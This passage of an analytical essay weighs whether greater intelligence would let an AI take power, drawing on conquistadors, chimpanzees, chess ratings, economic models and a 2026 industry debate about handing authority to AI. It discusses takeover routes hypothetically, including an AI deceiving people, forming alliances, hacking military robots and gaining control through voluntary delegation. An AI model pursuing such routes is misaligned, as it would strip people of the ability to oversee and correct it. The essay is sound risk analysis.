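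The comparison works only if the contest rewards skill as chess does. Even a very clever player cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". She guesses that many important tasks have a lot of it, but thinks the amount varies. If excellent AI prosecutors faced excellent AI defence lawyers, trial results might change little.

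Technology probably has more room to advance than politics. A general in 1500 could have understood most of the intrigues at a modern court but couldn't have imagined a nuclear weapon. An AI might therefore gain more power by inventing things than by scheming, as von Neumann gained authority over missiles through his physics. But Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann wouldn't drastically shorten such a project unless it could do the work of a large organisation.

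### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes seized power from much larger ones. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three European commanders of the early sixteenth century to argue that a group can take over without starting with more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few thousand.

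Critics reply that disease caused many of the deaths in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and an epidemic had probably helped start the civil war Pizarro found among the Incas. Disease gave Albuquerque little advantage, since people around the Indian Ocean already had much the same illnesses as Europeans. Local allies mattered too. Tens of thousands of Cortés's soldiers came from peoples who hated Aztec rule.

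These conquests are better evidence that a small group can take over than that intelligence is what enables it to. We have no reason to think the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs, and Pizarro probably couldn't read. The Spanish had steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard of it. An AI might have similar advantages in technology and knowledge. But we remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, and other expeditions failed, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 men survived.

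Their alliances also qualify Patel's argument. Cortés had no legitimate authority in Mexico, and few people there had reason to trust him. He gained power by offering his allies the defeat of their enemies, which they badly wanted. An AI could try the same with rival companies or governments.

### Chimpanzees and culture

People who expect AI to win often compare our position with that of chimpanzees, which are less intelligent than humans and now survive only where humans let them. A machine that surpassed us by as much might treat us the same way. The gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than the gap covered by any study of Swedish executives.

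The usual objection is that human power came from accumulated knowledge rather than intelligence. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were hunter-gatherers with little control over their surroundings, even though their brains were about as large as ours. Human power grew as people passed on what they had learned and later generations added to it. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary American who can order drinks from other continents. Barak and Edelman make much the same point about Newton, who didn't have to be cleverer than Archimedes because he could build on many more people's work.

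A 2007 experiment gives this objection some support. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Human adults, however, are far better than chimpanzees at both kinds of task.

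If culture explains human success, one extremely clever machine might be no more dangerous than Alice. Language may also have given humans a one-time gain that AI can't repeat. But AI systems start with our culture, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Their skills are also much easier to pass on than ours. A surgeon needs years to train a successor, who may never be as good, whereas a company can copy a trained model exactly in minutes. Grace herself thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

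The cultural explanation therefore gives less reason to worry about a lone genius and more reason to worry about a large group of machines that communicate. It also suggests limiting how freely copies of a model share information, a precaution that would do little against a single mind that was dangerous on its own.

### Beyond the human range

If the relationship between ability and success stayed linear beyond the human range, with a correlation of 0.3, an AI 10 SD above the human average in ability would on average be only 3 SD above it in success. The most powerful of the world's eight billion people would be about 6.3 SD above average. On this model, the AI would have a one in 3,700 chance of being more powerful than that person, and would need to be 21 SD above average in ability to have an even chance.

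A sceptic might find this comforting. But other relationships that look almost the same within the human range lead to completely different conclusions outside it. Here x is ability and the table gives expected success, both in SDs above the mean:

| Relationship | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 0.3x | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Levelling off: 0.33x ÷ (1 + 0.1x) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
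| Speeding up: 0.3x + 0.005x³ | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 8.0 |

At 3 SD, the three curves' predictions differ by less than 0.3 SD, while success varies by about 0.95 SD among people of equal ability. A researcher would need data on many people near that level to tell the curves apart, and the Swedish army's scores can't identify them because everyone in the top 4% received the same score. But at 10 SD, the second curve predicts a moderately successful professional, while the third predicts something more powerful than any person alive.

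Calling a machine 10 standard deviations more intelligent than us also doesn't describe anything it can do. Intelligence tests rank people and place them on a bell curve, so a score means that someone did better than a certain share of the population. There aren't nearly enough people for anyone to rank 10 standard deviations above the mean.

Applying the human correlation between ability and success to an AI also assumes that its circumstances are otherwise like a person's. Executives with the same test score differ in family, health, friends and luck, but they can all own property, sign contracts and vote. An AI may have none of those rights, but it may have a thousand copies. The correlation was measured among people, so it does not account for either difference.

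For these reasons, neither people who expect an AI takeover nor sceptics can use the line. A steep rise in earnings at the top of the Finnish ability scale doesn't show that the rise continues for machines.

In his mouse comparison, Bostrom treats the differences between people as tiny, and Yudkowsky has argued the same. Grace doubts this and gives chess as an example. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. Rough estimates put an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, so human skill covers a good part of the scale. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

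AI's much faster rise in mathematics might suggest that the human range there is narrower. But speed depends on how fast AI was improving as well as on how far it had to go. Nor would a wide human range protect us. Under the Elo system, a player's expected share of the points against an opponent rated d points lower is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a 50-point lead gives a player an expected score of 57%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%. A small lead is therefore hard to see in a single game, while a large one decides nearly every game. Whether a contest for power works like this depends on how far skill in it can exceed that of the best people, which studies of people can't measure.

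### What else would a machine have?

Much of the human evidence concerns people who were good at one thing and ordinary at others, like the Swedish political scientists who reasoned better than mayors but had less talent for leadership. But as one reader replied to Patel, a single AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social instincts. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this, because training aimed at persuasion greatly improved it.

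Barak and Edelman are sceptical of superhuman persuasion. They point out that being more intelligent than a dog can be little help in talking it out of a bone. But the dog's owner can usually get the bone by offering meat, and people control dogs mainly by controlling their food, movement and breeding. The comparison suggests that argument has limits, and that control of resources can make it unnecessary.

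Speed is a more certain advantage, but it helps only with the part of a task that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and a machine thinks s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s = 100, a project that is half thinking finishes about twice as fast, and one that is nine-tenths thinking finishes about nine times as fast. Writing software may be nearly all thinking, but building a factory or waiting for an election isn't. Grace likewise expects science to progress quickly where thinking was the obstacle and more slowly in fields like medicine.

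Many copies of an AI could make up for the weakness of a lone genius, though they would need computers, which people own. Grace thinks the total amount of mental work matters most. AI systems that together did slightly more mental work than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems that did as much as a million human civilisations probably could. Nobody knows where between those extremes a takeover would become possible.

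AI has serious disadvantages too. Grace points out that people have reason to avoid an AI whose goals they can't verify, even if it works as well as a person. An AI's owner also normally keeps the money it earns. An AI with no property, vote or legal rights would have to work through people, openly or by deceiving them. Deception doesn't always need great skill, as the operators who invented seven journalists showed.

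She adds that much of the argument for an AI takeover could apply equally to corporations. Large companies can do things no individual can, pursue goals that differ from the public's, and seek power, yet they haven't overthrown humanity. One possible reason is that they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or call the police. A company made up of AI agents would have no such people.

### Do groups show what individuals hide?

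Patel also borrows an argument from the economist Garett Jones, who found that intelligence matters much more to nations than to individuals. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages for a person, while a one-point higher national average goes with roughly 6% higher output per worker. A 15-point difference would therefore go with about 16% higher wages for a person and 140% higher output per worker for a country. Jones attributes the gap to able people saving more, cooperating more and making one another more productive.

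A model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 shows how this could happen. Suppose a product needs ten workers and is worthless if any of them makes a mistake:

| Workers | Chance that the product works |
|---|---|
| All ten right 95% of the time | 60% |
| One right 99% of the time, nine right 95% | 62% |
| All ten right 99% of the time | 90% |

Improving one worker hardly changes the result, so a study of individuals would find only a small benefit from ability, even though improving every worker raises output by half.

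The national figures are poor evidence. Jones relied partly on estimates of national IQ by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. For many countries they had no test results and used those of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a few dozen children at a Spanish institution for pupils with developmental disabilities. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn had left out many African studies with higher scores. Prosperity also raises test scores, through better food, health and schooling. In many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes to explain. Jones also used international school tests, which are better measurements, but those scores can also reflect wealth because rich countries can pay for better schools.

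Kremer's model doesn't depend on these data, and it fits AI rather well. A company that trains a better AI model can upgrade every copy on the same day, which no country can do with its workers. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat others through ordinary capitalist competition, without any single AI outwitting everyone. The main weakness of Kremer's model is that it treats workers' mistakes as independent, while copies of one AI model often fail together.

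Even if Patel is right, the firms' owners would get the profits, which would concentrate power among a few people before it gave any to the machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a way this could happen. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out. A small group that controlled military robots, or an AI that could hack into them, might not need the battalions. Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help the group with propaganda, political strategy and finding weaknesses in a constitution.

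This possibility weakens Patel's argument about trust. Leaders need trust because the soldiers and officials who carry out their orders can refuse. If machines do those jobs, whoever controls the machines needs much less consent. The human evidence comes entirely from a world in which power required the cooperation of many people, and AI could change that even if it isn't a brilliant strategist.

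### Could people hand power over?

An AI wouldn't have to win any contest if people gave it power voluntarily. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will eventually run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it is good. He detests it himself. Ball (2026) also made the argument in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture. A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had quoted someone building AI at a large company who could see no other future once superintelligence arrived. That person didn't want AI to rule, but preferred it to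 everyone dying.

The argument became public in late November. Mills (2026) reported in an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he had suggested that AI systems might one day lead scientific projects and give orders to people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

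Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its article. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

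A self-driving car is clearly completing a task rather than governing, but the distinction is less clear for a system that decides which patients get treatment or which research gets money, since governments make many such decisions. A society could also give away control one task at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People would still hold elections, but might no longer know enough to overrule the machines.

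Competition could push people to hand decisions to AI even if few of them wanted to. If a company that lets AI make its decisions grows 5% a year while a similar one doesn't grow, it will be 63% larger than the other after ten years. Ball told a Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go. He thinks people who expect a handover have so far overestimated its speed. Someone who had known five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

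Leaders who delegate power can't always take it back. Cummings lost his influence as soon as Johnson withdrew his support. But the Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries left their armies and estates to chief officials called mayors of the palace. The kings kept their title, while the soldiers came to follow the mayors. In 751 one mayor, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne. To take power back from an AI, people would need machines that still obeyed them and enough skill to do the work themselves, or at least to judge it.

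The leaders of the AI companies say they want to keep that ability. At a conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei had already complained that rivals repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. He too thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including AI that develops more powerful AI with little supervision. But a company that accepted such a limit alone could lose customers to one that didn't, so the limit would probably last only if competitors had to accept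 it too.
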